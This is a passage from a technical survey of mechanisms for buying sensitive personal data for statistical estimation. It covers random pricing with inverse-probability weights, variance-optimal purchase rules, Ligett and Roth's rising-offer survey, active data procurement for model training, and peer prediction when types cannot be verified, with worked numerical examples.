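The buyer can implement any decreasing A by drawing a separate random price for each person, so that the price is at least x with probability A(x). A person with cost x sells if the price covers her cost, so she sells with probability A(x). She cannot affect her price, so answering truthfully is a dominant strategy, and she never sells at a loss.

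If we round the privacy costs in the running example to two levels, the 9,000 people with costs below $10 all have a cost of $5, and the 1,000 people with higher costs all have a cost of $15. The buyer knows these numbers, but doesn't know that the condition is far more common in the second group. The buyer offers each person $15 with probability 10% and $5 with probability 30%, and otherwise makes no offer.

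| | Cost $5 | Cost $15 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability of purchase | 40% | 10% |
| Expected purchases | 3,600 | 100 |
| Expected purchases with the condition | 400 | 100 |
| Weight of each record | 2.5 | 10 |
| Expected weighted count of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected payments | $27,000 | $1,500 |

The weighted estimate averages 2,000 cases, the true number. Without the weights, the buyer would find the condition in 13.5% of the records and estimate about 1,350 cases.

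A has to be decreasing in any truthful scheme. Take two people with costs x₁ < x₂, and let P(x) be the average price for a seller who reports a cost of x. Neither person gains by imitating the other if

A(x₁) · (P(x₁) − x₁) ≥ A(x₂) · (P(x₂) − x₁) and

A(x₂) · (P(x₂) − x₂) ≥ A(x₁) · (P(x₁) − x₂).

Adding the two inequalities gives (x₂ − x₁) · (A(x₁) − A(x₂)) ≥ 0, so the person with the higher cost cannot be more likely to sell. Roth and Schoenebeck also prove that a random price costs the buyer no more on average than any other truthful scheme with the same differentiable A.

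*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes an equivalent scheme in which each person chooses from a list of prices, each paired with a probability of selling. In the example, the list would offer a 40% chance of selling at $7.50 or a 10% chance of selling at $15. People with a cost of $5 gain $1 on average from either option, so they are willing to choose the first. People with a cost of $15 would lose money on the first, so they choose the second.

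### Why the weights remove the bias

Let zᵢ be 1 if person i has the condition and 0 if she does not. She adds zᵢ/A(xᵢ) to the estimate if she sells and nothing otherwise, so her expected contribution is

A(xᵢ) · zᵢ/A(xᵢ) + (1 − A(xᵢ)) · 0 = zᵢ.

Adding this up over everyone gives the true number of cases. The proof works for any relation between costs and types, because the buyer draws the price without knowing the person's type. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

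The cost distribution does not appear in the proof either. If the buyer has the distribution wrong, the total payment and the variance will differ from the plan, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as A is positive for everyone. Suppose only 40% of people with the condition would accept $10, although none has a cost above $20. The type-dependent menu then gives an average estimate of 1,600 cases, while the weighted estimate still averages 2,000.

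The weights cannot correct for people who never sell. If costs ranged up to $25 for people with the condition but the highest possible price was $20, the buyer would miss 400 cases. The buyer could prevent this by occasionally offering much more than $20.

Such offers can be affordable even if costs have no upper limit. In an example from Roth and Schoenebeck, all costs are at least $1, and a person with cost x sells with probability A(x) = 1/x². Those who sell receive 2x on average, so the expected payment per person is 2/x, which is at most $2. The drawback is variance, since the record of a seller with a cost of $100 counts 10,000 times.

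This does not contradict Fleischer and Lyu's impossibility result for unlimited costs, which depends on perfect data privacy. Roth and Schoenebeck count only the sale itself as a cost.

### The least variance for a given budget

Many choices of A fit the same budget, and all of them give unbiased estimates, so the buyer wants the one with the smallest variance. Let q(x) be the share of people with cost x who have the condition. If the n people are random draws from a larger population, the variance of the estimated count is

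n · (E[q(x)/A(x)] − (E[q(x)])²),

where E denotes an average over the cost distribution. Since the buyer doesn't know q, the goal is to choose A to minimise this variance under the worst possible q, while keeping the expected payments within a budget B.

The expected payments are n · E[φ(x) · A(x)], where φ is the virtual cost,

φ(x) = x + F(x)/f(x).

Here F(x) is the share of the population with costs of at most x, and f is the density. The second term is the extra payment to people with lower costs. In the two-level example, suppose the buyer raises the offer from $5 to $15 for another 1% of people. This brings in 10 more people with a cost of $15, for $150, but also gives 90 people with a cost of $5 an extra $10 each, for $900. The 10 additional records therefore cost $1,050, so the virtual cost is $105 for people whose actual cost is $15 and $5 for people whose actual cost is $5.

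Roth and Schoenebeck simplify the problem by minimising E[1/A(x)], which bounds the worst-case variance. A small increase in A(x) adds φ(x) to the bill and lowers this bound in proportion to 1/A(x)². The best rule balances the two at every cost, so A is inversely proportional to the square root of the virtual cost. If the virtual cost rises with x, the rule is

A(x) = min(1, √(α/φ(x))),

where the buyer sets α to use up the budget. The next table compares ways to spend $28,500 in the two-level example. The standard errors are for the worst case, in which everyone has the condition.

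| Purchase probability at $5 | Purchase probability at $15 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19% | 206 |
| 50% | 5.7% | 160 |
| 40% | 10% | 150.0 |
| 42.0% (optimal) | 9.2% (optimal) | 149.6 |

In the first row, the buyer offers $15 to a random 19% of people. This gives a representative sample that needs no correction, but the standard error is more than a third larger than at the optimum. Small changes near the optimum make almost no difference to the standard error.

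### The exact optimum

Chen and colleagues minimise the worst-case variance itself instead of a bound on it. They treat the problem as a game between the buyer, who chooses A, and an adversary, who chooses q to make the variance as large as possible. If virtual costs rise with actual costs, the optimal rule is

A(x) = Ā if φ(x) is at or below a cutoff, and α/√φ(x) if it is above,

where the budget and the cost distribution determine Ā, α and the cutoff. Everyone with a low enough cost therefore has the same chance of selling.

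Roth and Schoenebeck's rule can be wasteful because it sets the purchase probability too high for the people with the lowest costs. An adversary can then give none of these people the condition. Their records add nothing to the variance, so the buyer has spent money on precision where it was not needed. Chen and colleagues lower this probability until the adversary no longer gains by changing how many of these people have the condition.

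With the original uniform costs and a budget of $30,000, the buyer under Roth and Schoenebeck's rule buys from everyone with a cost below $0.32. Under the exact optimum, everyone with a cost below $1.18 sells with probability 53%, and the probability falls to 26% at a cost of $5, 18% at $10 and 7% at $20. The worst-case variance is only 0.7% lower than under the simpler rule. With a budget of $100,000, the variance is about 6% lower, and everyone with a cost up to $7.85 sells with the same probability. The two rules are the same when the budget is small relative to even the lowest virtual cost, as in the two-level example.

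Chen and colleagues also extend their method to regression. A buyer might want to know how the severity of a disease depends on age and sex. The buyer pays for records at random as before and finds the coefficients θ that minimise the weighted sum

Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ · θ)² / A(xᵢ)

over the purchased records, where yᵢ is the severity and sᵢ lists the person's age and sex. Privacy costs may depend on the part of the severity that age and sex do not explain, but not on age and sex themselves. The method would not cover a population in which older people care more about privacy.

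The optimal rule for regression again uses the square root of the virtual cost, but people with intermediate costs may now have the same purchase probability. The unexplained parts must average zero, so the adversary cannot make them all large and positive. In the worst case, the largest ones belong to people with high costs, whose records have the largest weights. The buyer therefore purchases from these people more often than under the simple square-root rule. Using one probability for intermediate costs keeps the purchase probability from rising with cost, which would break truthfulness.

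### What the buyer gives up compared with a menu

Payments here depend on cost, and two people with the same cost face the same random prices whatever their types. Under a type-dependent menu, two people with the condition receive the same average payment even if their costs differ. The buyer needs to know less in advance than under the menu, but in the running example $30,000 buys about 2,800 records under the exact optimum instead of 5,000. The standard error from sampling is about 121 cases, compared with 45 under the menu.

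Adding differential privacy widens the gap. A single record can count up to 13.5 times, so at ε = 0.1 the noise on the estimate needs a scale of about 135. Under the menu, where every record counts twice, the scale is 20.

The buyer also has to learn each seller's cost to calculate the weight. A person who accepts $15 could have a cost of $5 or $15, and her record should count 2.5 times if her cost is $5 and 10 times if it is $15. If the buyer asked her after the sale, she would have no reason to answer honestly, because her answer could no longer affect the price. The buyer therefore has to ask everyone before drawing the prices, or let people reveal their costs by choosing from a list of probabilities and prices.

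A buyer who knows or discovers how costs relate to types can infer a person's condition from these reports. In the running example, the buyer would purchase only about 77 records from the 1,000 people with costs above $10, and the other 923 would have revealed their condition without being paid. The scheme therefore fails Fleischer and Lyu's requirement of perfect data privacy. If all 1,000 people declined to take part to avoid revealing their condition, the weighted estimate would fall to about 1,000 cases.

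In *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, Chen and Zheng (2018) present a method that does not require a known cost distribution. They acknowledge that people who care about privacy may hesitate to report their costs. They also ask whether a buyer could improve the estimate by using reported costs to predict the data of people who did not sell. Doing so would make reporting a cost even more revealing.

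### When data leak through other people

So far, we have assumed that people who don't sell their data lose nothing when others sell theirs. Liao, Su and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*. On a health platform, for example, patients with the same disease may have similar data, so the data some of them share can reveal something about the others.

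In their model, a person who stays off the platform still loses g(x) through these leaks. If she joins but the buyer does not select her record, she loses h(x), which is at least as large. If she sells, she bears her full cost x. She may also benefit from using the platform. When she decides whether to join, she compares her expected outcome with a loss of g(x) rather than zero.

Suppose joining has no other costs or benefits, and leaks cost each person 40% of her cost x whether she sells or not. In the two-level example, selling then adds $3 to the loss of a person with a cost of $5, and $9 to the loss of a person with a cost of $15. The flat price that everyone would accept falls from $15 to $9, and the buyer's total bill falls from $150,000 to $90,000. People with a cost of $15 accept the $9, but end up $6 worse off than if the buyer had never come.

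Liao and colleagues assume that h(x) = b · x, where b is a fraction that grows with the number of people who join and with the correlation between their data. The virtual cost becomes

(1 − b) · (x + F(x)/f(x)).

With b = 0.4, the same budget can buy each record with a probability about two thirds higher, up to 100%. Payments fall as the correlation rises, unless it also increases the extra loss from joining. Total payments can rise or fall as more people join, because there are more people to pay but each will accept less.

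Liao and colleagues suggest that this may explain the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but do little to protect it. A person may ask a low price because she has already lost most of her privacy, not because she cares little about it. For the same reason, a small pilot may overstate what people will ask for in the main purchase, when more of their neighbours are selling.

Liao and colleagues add that differential privacy does not solve this problem, because the harm comes from correlations with other people's data. Sun (2026) studies a similar harm in consumer markets in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*. A firm that discloses one customer's data can change the prices similar customers face, but it ignores their losses.

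### When some bias is worth accepting

Roth and Schoenebeck left open whether a buyer who cares about total error should insist on an unbiased estimate. A few people with very high costs can make such an estimate extremely imprecise. Suppose 9,900 people have a cost of $5 and 100 have a cost of $500. With a budget of $30,000, the best unbiased scheme has only a 0.3% chance of buying each expensive record. In most surveys the buyer gets none of them, and when the buyer does get one from someone with the condition, it adds about 329 cases to the estimate. If everyone had the condition, the standard error would be 236 cases.

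If the buyer ignored the 100 expensive people and spent the whole budget on the others, the standard error would fall to about 80. The estimate would miss at most 100 cases, and even if it missed all of them, the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, would be about 128, just over half that of the unbiased estimate.

Chen and Zheng use the same idea to shorten a confidence interval for the share of people with the condition. Their approximately optimal mechanism averages virtual costs over any range where they do not rise steadily, then ignores everyone whose virtual cost is above a threshold. It raises the upper end of the interval by the share of people ignored, in case they all have the condition. In the example, this adds one percentage point.

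Liao and colleagues let the buyer choose how much weight to give bias and variance. For a fixed share of people joining, the best rule has the same form as before, with a constant probability at low virtual costs and an inverse square root above. Making more people willing to join reduces the possible bias, but leaves less money for buying each record with a high probability. If a share θ of people join and a share m of them have the condition, the worst-case bias in the estimated proportion is

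(1 − θ) · (1 − m).

In the two-level example, if the 1,000 people with a cost of $15 stay out, θ is 0.9 and m is 11.1%. The bias is then 8.9 percentage points, or 889 cases, which is far too large to accept for a modest reduction in variance.

Even a buyer with a small budget may therefore want everyone to join, and can stay within that budget by buying each record with a low probability. Liao and colleagues prove that, with a small enough budget, this is optimal if the benefit of joining grows quickly enough as more people join. It is also optimal if the extra privacy loss from joining grows slowly enough.

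## Setting prices with no knowledge of costs

A buyer who doesn't know the distribution of costs, either for each type or for the whole population, can still learn what people will accept while buying from them. Ligett and Roth do this by raising a single offer until almost everyone accepts it. Other methods set a new price for each person who arrives.

### Raising the offer until almost everyone accepts

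Ligett and Roth imagine a surveyor who stands on a street corner and makes offers to random passers-by. The surveyor chooses an accuracy a, such as 0.1 for an error of at most 10 percentage points, and a privacy level ε equal to a. The survey then runs in rounds:

1. In round j, approach a new random group of 100(ln j + 1)/a² people.
2. Offer each of them (1 + η)^j dollars, where η is a fixed increase such as 10%.
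3. Count the acceptances and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.
4. If the noisy count is below 1 − a/8 of the group, start another round with a new group and a higher offer. Otherwise stop.
5. Count the people in the last group who accepted and have the condition, add new Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and divide by the size of the whole group.

With a = 0.1, the first group has 10,000 people, and the surveyor stops once about 98.75% of a group accept. The surveyor then counts everyone who refused as healthy, but by that point too few people refuse to change the estimate much.

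Ligett and Roth prove that the error is at most a with probability above two thirds. The share of people with the condition in the last group may differ from the true share by up to a/4. Refusals can add up to another a/4, half because the target allows some refusals and half because noise in the count can end the survey slightly early. Noise in the final estimate adds at most a/4. The total is at most 3a/4, or 7.5 percentage points when a is 10 percentage points, and the probability that any of these limits fails is at most one quarter.

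### What the rising offers cost

In the running example, the first group alone would use up the whole database. Suppose instead that the surveyor works in a city of several million people with the same proportions and costs, and raises the offer by 10% each round. In round 30, the offer is $17.45 and about 97.4% of people accept, which is too few to end the survey. In round 31, the offer rises to $19.19, about 99.2% accept, and the survey ends. The estimate is about 19.2%, close to the true 20%.

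But the surveyor has approached about 1.09 million people and paid about $6.2 million. About $5.4 million went to people in earlier rounds, whose records the estimate doesn't use because the lower offers attracted a biased sample. A buyer who knew that $20 was enough for everyone could have paid 10,000 people a total of $200,000. Ligett and Roth say they didn't try to optimise the constants, so a practical version could use much smaller groups.

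Their cost guarantee concerns how the bill grows. They compare it with the bill of a buyer who knows everyone's costs but has to offer everyone the same price, and who wants an error of at most a/32. Let V be the value of v that all but a share a/8 of the population are at or below, which is $187.50 in the example. The informed buyer must pay at least a constant multiple of V/a. The surveyor's expected bill is at most a constant multiple of

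ln ln(aV) · V/a + 1/a².

The double logarithm, which grows very slowly, appears because the group size grows with the logarithm of the round number, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the final price. The last term covers the case where even the first offer is higher than necessary.

Ligett and Roth's introductory example has a surveyor double the price each round, but their proof requires each increase to be less than 3/17, or about 17.6%. Even once the price is high enough, noise can keep the survey going with a probability of up to 17/20 in each round. If the price rose faster than the chance of the survey still running fell, rare long surveys could make the expected bill infinite.

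Using a new group each time also matters, because anyone who knew a better offer was coming would wait for it. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, study rising prices that the same people see in every round. In their example, a mobile network has trained a model on its customers' data and pays them not to have the data deleted. Each customer does best to make all her sales in a single round, and chooses the round by weighing a higher price against the risk that the network will stop buying. In 5,000 simulated runs, the scheme achieved at least 99% of the welfare of personalised prices based on full knowledge of customers' preferences. But the paper assumes that the network cares only about how much data it keeps, so it loses nothing if the sellers are unrepresentative.

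### People who refuse can still lose

Ligett and Roth call the rounds of offers the "Harassment Mechanism", because people can refuse an offer but cannot avoid hearing it. The surveyor does not pay people for the information they reveal by refusing.

Suppose a woman with the condition has a v of $200. In the last round she is offered $19.19 for her data, and her privacy cost for the data is $20. In the worst case, her decision reveals as much about her as the data would, so either decision costs her an additional $20. She ends up $20 worse off if she refuses and $20.81 worse off if she accepts, so she refuses. She would have been better off avoiding the offer by taking another street.

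The scheme is thus not individually rational in the usual sense. Ligett and Roth accept this to avoid Ghosh and Roth's impossibility theorem, and limit the harm by using each decision only in a differentially private way. Outsiders see the offers, the number of people approached and a noisy count of acceptances, but the surveyor also sees each person's decision. Everyone without the condition accepts an offer above $10, so the roughly 360 people who refuse in the last round have all revealed to the surveyor that they have the condition.

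### A price for every possible record

Ligett and Roth's surveyor pays the same for every record in a group, even if some records would teach her much more than others. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lets prices depend on the data. Its buyer wants to train a model to predict, for example, whether a patient has a disease. People arrive one at a time, and each sees a menu with a price for every possible record. A person sells if the price for her record covers her cost. The buyer then pays that price, learns both the record and her cost, and updates the model before the next person arrives.

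Let D measure how much a record would teach the current model. Formally, it is the size of the gradient of the model's error on that record, meaning how steeply the error changes as the model's parameters change. Write costs as fractions of the highest possible cost, so that c lies between 0 and 1. The buyer draws the price for the record at random so that

Pr[price ≥ c] = min(1, D/(K√c)),

where K is a number that the buyer sets to fit the budget. More instructive records get higher prices on average, and a larger K lowers all prices.

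Suppose D is 0.5, K is 2 and the highest cost is $20. The lowest possible price is then D²/K² = 0.0625 times the highest cost, or $1.25. Half of the prices are below $5, and a quarter are exactly $20.

| Privacy cost | Probability of selling | Average price if she sells | Weight of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 or less | 100% | $8.75 | 1 |
| $5 | 50% | $15.00 | 2 |
| $10 | 35% | $18.28 | 2.8 |
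| $20 | 25% | $20.00 | 4 |

The weights are inverse probabilities, as in Roth and Schoenebeck's scheme, and keep the model from being biased towards people with low costs. After the last person, the buyer averages every version of the model to get the final one.

The square root comes from minimising the learning error for a given budget. If q is the probability of buying a record, the error bound grows with the sum of D²/q over all records. A buyer who paid people only their costs would spend, on average, the sum of q · c. Minimising the first sum while holding the second fixed makes q proportional to D/√c. A real buyer pays the posted price, which is usually higher than the cost, and the best rule for that case isn't known. Abernethy and colleagues keep the same rule and choose a larger K.

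This method can also estimate the share of people who have a condition. The model is then a single number, the estimated share. Its error on a record is half the squared difference between that number and 1 for people with the condition, or 0 for people without it, and D is the difference itself, without the squaring or halving. If the current estimate is 50%, D is 0.5 for both types and the table applies to everyone. If the estimate falls to 20%, D is 0.8 for people with the condition and 0.2 for people without it. At a cost of $5, a person with the condition then sells with probability 80%, and a person without it sells with probability 20%.

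The resulting menu has one price for each type, like Fleischer and Lyu's. They set payments to make both types equally likely to accept, but here the buyer aims to buy more often from the more surprising type, so a refusal reveals information about a person's type. When the estimate is 20%, a refusal lowers the chance that a person has the condition to about 11%, if the observer doesn't know which prices the buyer drew.

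### The budget and the price of strategic behaviour

The budget depends on two averages over all the people who arrive. Let γ be the average of D√c, and γ_max the average of D alone, which is what γ would be if everyone had the highest cost. With T people and a budget B, also measured in units of the highest cost, expected spending stays within the budget if K is at least

(T/B) · (2γ_max − γ).

If D is 0.5 for all 10,000 people in the running example, the expected bill at K = 2 is about $74,000. Keeping it below $30,000 requires a K of about 5.

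Abernethy and colleagues prove that the final model's expected error exceeds that of the best model of its kind by at most a constant multiple of

√(γ · γ_max) / √B,

or of 1/√T if that is larger. Quadrupling the budget therefore halves the bound, until the number of people becomes the limit. The buyer needs to know γ and γ_max only roughly. A buyer who knows just the average cost μ can still get a bound, with μ^(1/4) in place of √(γ · γ_max).

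The buyer can learn from the records cheaply even when the average cost is high. If the records of people with high costs add little to the model, D is small where c is large, and γ is small. If the most instructive records are also the most expensive, as they may be for a rare and embarrassing condition, γ is large and the buyer needs more money.

If the buyer could pay people exactly their costs, the bound would be γ/√B. Abernethy and colleagues call the difference between the two bounds a "price of strategic behavior". In the running example with equal D, γ is about half of γ_max, so the buyer's bound is 1.4 times as high as γ/√B, and the buyer needs about twice the budget to compensate. If everyone's cost were 1% of the maximum, the bound would be 3.2 times as high and the buyer would need ten times the budget. For the step-by-step learning problem behind these results, Abernethy and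 colleagues show that no method can improve on γ/√B by more than a constant factor, but they leave open whether better prices could come closer to it.

They also simulate the method on 8,503 training images of handwritten digits, using a model that has to separate 8s and 9s from 1s and 4s. One buyer uses their price rule and starts with no knowledge of costs, adjusting K based on its purchases so far and its rate of spending. A naive buyer offers the maximum price for every image until the money runs out, and a third buyer has no budget limit and buys every image. In the first experiment, costs are uniform and unrelated to the images, and the results are averages of 4,000 trials.

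In the second experiment, 20% of the images have the maximum cost and the rest are free. The expensive images are either a random selection or only 4s and 9s, which look alike but belong to opposite categories. Over 2,000 trials, the naive buyer did equally well in both cases because it pays the maximum for everything. The price rule is affected by which images are expensive, since γ is larger when they are the confusing digits. Abernethy and colleagues report success adjusting K during the purchase. But the costs are artificial and the simulated sellers always accept any price that covers their cost, so the experiments test the learning without testing how people behave.

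Recent work on buying data for models keeps the idea of paying for what a record teaches but often drops the random prices. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) considers a buyer who already knows some facts about each case and pays for the missing one, its label. The buyer purchases a label only if the expected improvement in the model justifies the price. Huang and Pinson (2026), in *QueryMarket*, extend this to cases that arrive one at a time, such as readings for a solar power forecast. The seller names a price, and the buyer bids

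φ · ln(1 + u/λ),

where u is the model's uncertainty about the case, λ is the weight the model keeps on older data at each step, and φ is what the buyer will pay per unit of information. The buyer purchases the label if the bid is at least the asking price, the uncertainty is high by recent standards and the budget allows it. In the solar task, this gave a better long-run balance of error and cost than the alternatives.

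The rule has two weaknesses for a survey of a sensitive condition. A seller who is paid her own asking price can gain by asking for more than her cost. The buyer also never purchases a record whose price exceeds the bid, so weighting cannot correct the bias if prices depend on the label.

### Learning costs as people arrive

Chen and Zheng return to the simpler task of estimating a population average. Their buyer knows the number of people n, the budget B and the highest possible cost C, but nothing else about costs. People arrive in random order and report their costs. For person i, the buyer does the following:

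1. List the costs that the previous i − 1 people reported, and add C to the list.
2. Work out the best purchase rule for a population with exactly these i costs and a total budget of B√i/(4√n).
3. Ask person i for her cost, and apply the rule to decide the probability of buying her record and the payment.
4. If she sells, weight her record by 1 divided by that probability.

The estimate is unbiased because the buyer fixes each rule before hearing the person's cost, and the rule gives every cost up to C some chance of a sale. People report honestly because a report affects only the person's own sale and the prices offered to later people. Including C in the list ensures the rule covers people whose costs are higher than any the buyer has seen.

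As in Roth and Schoenebeck's scheme, the purchase probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the virtual cost, but with a short list of costs, virtual costs don't always rise with actual costs. Chen and Zheng give the example of three people with costs of $1, $10 and $11. Raising the price from $1 to $10 brings in the second person for $10 and gives the first an extra $9, so the second person's virtual cost is $19. Raising it again to $11 brings in the third person for $11 and gives the other two an extra $1 each, so the third person's virtual cost is $13. The buyer therefore treats the second and third people alike, using their average virtual cost of $16. Unless the budget is large enough to make a purchase certain, each is a quarter as likely to sell as the first person.

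The budget formula gives larger allowances to people who arrive early. The buyer knows little about costs at that stage, and a small allowance would make mistakes more damaging. Person i's allowance is B/(4√(n · i)). With $30,000 and 10,000 people, this is $75 for the first person, $7.50 for the hundredth and $0.75 for the last. Since no cost exceeds $20, the first 14 people get $20 each. The allowances add up to about half the budget, which leaves a margin for error.

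Chen and Zheng prove that expected spending stays within the budget and that nobody loses by taking part, if reporting a cost is harmless. The worst-case variance is at most 16 times the worst-case variance under the best rule for a buyer who knows all the costs in advance, plus some smaller terms. In the running example, the informed buyer's worst-case standard error is about 190 cases, while the guarantee for the uninformed buyer is about 870. The actual figure should be much lower. If the buyer can soon estimate the costs well, the smaller shares for later arrivals imply a standard error of about 340 cases.

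Chen and Zheng point out that if a buyer spent nothing at first and only collected reports until the cost distribution was clear, the first people to arrive would have no reason to report honestly, because their reports would not affect what they earn. A version of Chen and Zheng's method produces a confidence interval whose expected length is at most about 25 times that of their approximately optimal interval for known costs, plus smaller terms.

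### What each method needs and whom it protects

| | Ligett and Roth | Abernethy and colleagues | Chen and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of costs | None | Highest cost and a rough average | Highest cost |
| How people arrive | Random groups from a large population | Random records, with costs in any pattern | A fixed population in random order |
| What the buyer fixes | Accuracy | Expected budget | Expected budget |
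| Guarantee | Error at most a, with probability above 2/3 | Error close to that of the best model | Unbiased estimate with limited variance |
| Who reveals a cost | Nobody directly | People who sell | Everyone |
| Differential privacy | Yes | No | No |

Chen and Zheng's method has the same privacy problem as Roth and Schoenebeck's, because everyone has to report a cost. Chen and Zheng acknowledge that they assume people don't mind reporting it.

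Abernethy and colleagues need costs only from people who sell, but again the buyer cannot rely on answers given after the sale. They suggest that a hospital could collect each person's record and cost, compare the cost with the posted price, and pass on only the completed sales to the buyer. Alternatively, each person could submit her cost in encrypted form before seeing the price and reveal it only if she accepts. Either method hides the costs of people who refuse. The menus can still leak information about earlier sellers, because the buyer bases each new menu on a model trained on their records.

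These methods also rely on verified data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) deals with contributors who might invent data, but assumes that their costs are known and leaves unknown costs to future work. In its equilibrium, the two contributors with the lowest costs collect all the data. This works when anyone can sample the same distribution, but a health survey of only the people with the lowest costs would be biased.

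A buyer can learn what prices to post without asking about costs. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a broker who posts one price to a buyer and another to a seller, and learns only whether the trade goes through. Because the broker wants profit, it needs to know how many people refuse, but not their types.

Ligett and Roth's surveyor could also use the records from the earlier rounds to learn about types. At $9.85, about 9.9% of a group accept and have the condition. The last round shows that about 19.2% of people have it, so roughly half of those with the condition accept $9.85. At $5.05, about 40% of a group accept and do not have the condition, which is about half of the 80.8% who appear healthy. These prices are close to the $10 and $5 on Fleischer and Lyu's menu. The surveyor would have to tell people in the earlier rounds about this extra use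 of their records and add noise to the counts, but could then offer a type-dependent menu in the next survey without a separate pilot.

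## When the type cannot simply be verified

The menu works only if the buyer can check the type of anyone who accepts. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, point out that earlier work on paying for sensitive data makes the same assumption, that people can lie about their costs but not about their data. If the buyer has to rely on people to report their own type, a menu with different payments rewards lying.

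### Everyone claims the better-paid type

Suppose the buyer offers $10 to people with the condition and $5 to people without it, and believes whatever they say. All 8,000 healthy people have privacy costs of $10 or less, so they all accept and claim to be ill. Of the people with the condition, the 1,000 with costs of $10 or less accept as planned. The buyer pays $90,000 instead of $30,000 and receives 9,000 claims of illness. Dividing the claims by 0.5 gives an estimate of 18,000 cases, and the last step of the procedure reduces this to 10,000, the size of the database. The 1,000 people who refuse all have the condition, so refusing reveals that a person has it.

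Smaller payments still reward lying as long as one is higher than the other. Equal payments remove that reward, but they are a flat price and bring back the selection bias.

In practice only some people lie. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, ran a randomised survey experiment with 2,275 US adults. When they offered payment, an estimated 10.5% to 22.8% of ineligible people lied about being eligible. If the same share of healthy people lied to the buyer and everyone else was honest, the estimate would be between 3,680 and about 5,650 cases. Each percentage point of healthy people who lie adds 160 cases, so one liar per 300 healthy people causes an error as large as the typical error from sampling and privacy noise.

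The comparison is rough, because people in the experiment could lie to qualify for a paid study, while here lying earns an extra $5. Larger payments did not increase lying in the experiment, and *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* concludes that it is uncertain whether smaller ones would reduce it. Online, the same person may also claim a payment many times. *Digital Deception* describes how paid surveys attract bots and coordinated fraud.

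### What counts as verification

When people's types are already in a database, as Fleischer and Lyu assume, the buyer sees who refuses but not those people's records, as long as the database's keeper releases records only with consent.

If the buyer instead asks for documents or a blood sample, as Ligett and Roth suggest, people who refuse hand over nothing, but the buyer still sees them refuse. A blood test also complicates the menu, because a person may not know her type until the result arrives. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the condition, the menu is worth $6 to her on average, whatever her type turns out to be, so acceptance rates may differ from those the buyer planned.

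A trusted intermediary can limit what the buyer learns. If a hospital handles the sales, as Abernethy and colleagues suggest, the buyer receives only a blank signal when someone refuses. With a posted menu, the hospital could also count the acceptances, add the privacy noise and make the payments. The buyer would then never learn who refused, but would still need equal acceptance rates to avoid bias.

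Cryptography offers another form of verification. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) proposes that people randomise their own answers and prove that they started from a value signed by a reputable authority. The buyer can trust the answer without seeing the signed value, and if someone refuses, the buyer learns only that they refused. But randomising each answer separately adds far more noise than randomising a total. At ε = 0.1, a person would give her true answer only about 52.5% of the time. With 5,000 sellers, the standard error would be about 1,400 cases, compared with 28 from the Laplace noise on the menu's estimate. The payment also has to depend on the true answer, so the buyer would need a way to pay people without seeing the amounts.

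If checks are expensive, the buyer can check a random share of claims and pay nothing to anyone caught lying. The buyer needs to check some $5 claims as well as $10 claims, because people with the condition might deny it to protect their privacy. If they lost no privacy by denying it, anyone with the condition and a privacy cost above $5 would be better off claiming to be healthy and taking the $5. Only 500 people would then admit to the condition, and the buyer would estimate 1,000 cases.

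Suppose a liar loses no privacy unless the buyer discovers the lie. Honesty is then the best choice if the buyer checks just over two thirds of the $10 claims and one third of the $5 claims. For example, a healthy person with a privacy cost of $5 gains nothing by selling honestly. If the buyer checked exactly two thirds of the $10 claims and she claimed to be ill, she would have a one-third chance of receiving $10 and a two-thirds chance of losing $5 worth of privacy. On average she would gain nothing, so checking slightly more makes lying worse than honesty. The buyer would make about 2,000 checks instead of 5,000.

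### Comparing a person's answer with everyone else's

A buyer who cannot check anything could pay everyone the same price. A lie would then benefit a person only if it changed the published estimate in her favour. Differential privacy keeps that benefit small, a property Ligett and Roth call "almost-truthfulness". But it also gives people little reason to be honest, and it cannot offset the extra $5 that a lie earns under the menu.

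Ghosh and colleagues reward honesty directly through peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. This works if a person can learn something about the population from her own type. Suppose everyone thinks the condition is equally likely to affect 10% or 30% of people. Someone who has the condition should expect 25% of other people to have it, while someone who doesn't should expect 18.75%.

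The buyer proceeds as follows:

1. Ask each person whether she has the condition, and count anyone who refuses as healthy.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the number who say yes.
3. Convert each person's answer into the matching prediction, 25% or 18.75%.
4. Pay her according to how close this prediction is to the noisy share among everyone else.

The payments use the Brier score, a standard way to reward forecasts. If a person believes the share is p but submits the prediction q, her average score is

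1 − 2(p − 2pq + q²).

This is highest when q = p, and a wrong prediction lowers it by 2(p − q)². Ghosh and colleagues shift and scale the score so that an honest answer earns the same on average for both types. Since the highest privacy cost in the running example is $20, the buyer can set that average at $20 and the average for a lie at zero. Ignoring the noise, the payments are:

| Answer | If 10% have the condition | If 30% have it | Average if honest | Average if lying |
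|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have it" | −$28 | $36 | $20 | $0 |
| "I don't have it" | $48 | −$16 | $20 | $0 |

The buyer has to know what people believe about how common the condition is, but needs only a rough upper limit on their costs. A person must also learn nothing about other people from her own cost beyond what she can learn from her type. The privacy loss can be anything up to ε · v, whereas Fleischer and Lyu require it to equal ε · v. Everyone has to trust the surveyor. Outsiders may see the estimate and other people's payments, but not the payment to the person whose privacy is at stake.

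Suppose all but a share α of people have a v below some threshold, and α is less than half the gap between the two predictions, or about 3.1 percentage points here. If the payments cover costs up to that threshold, everyone below it does best to take part honestly as long as the others do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated share is at most

α + ln(2/δ)/(εn).

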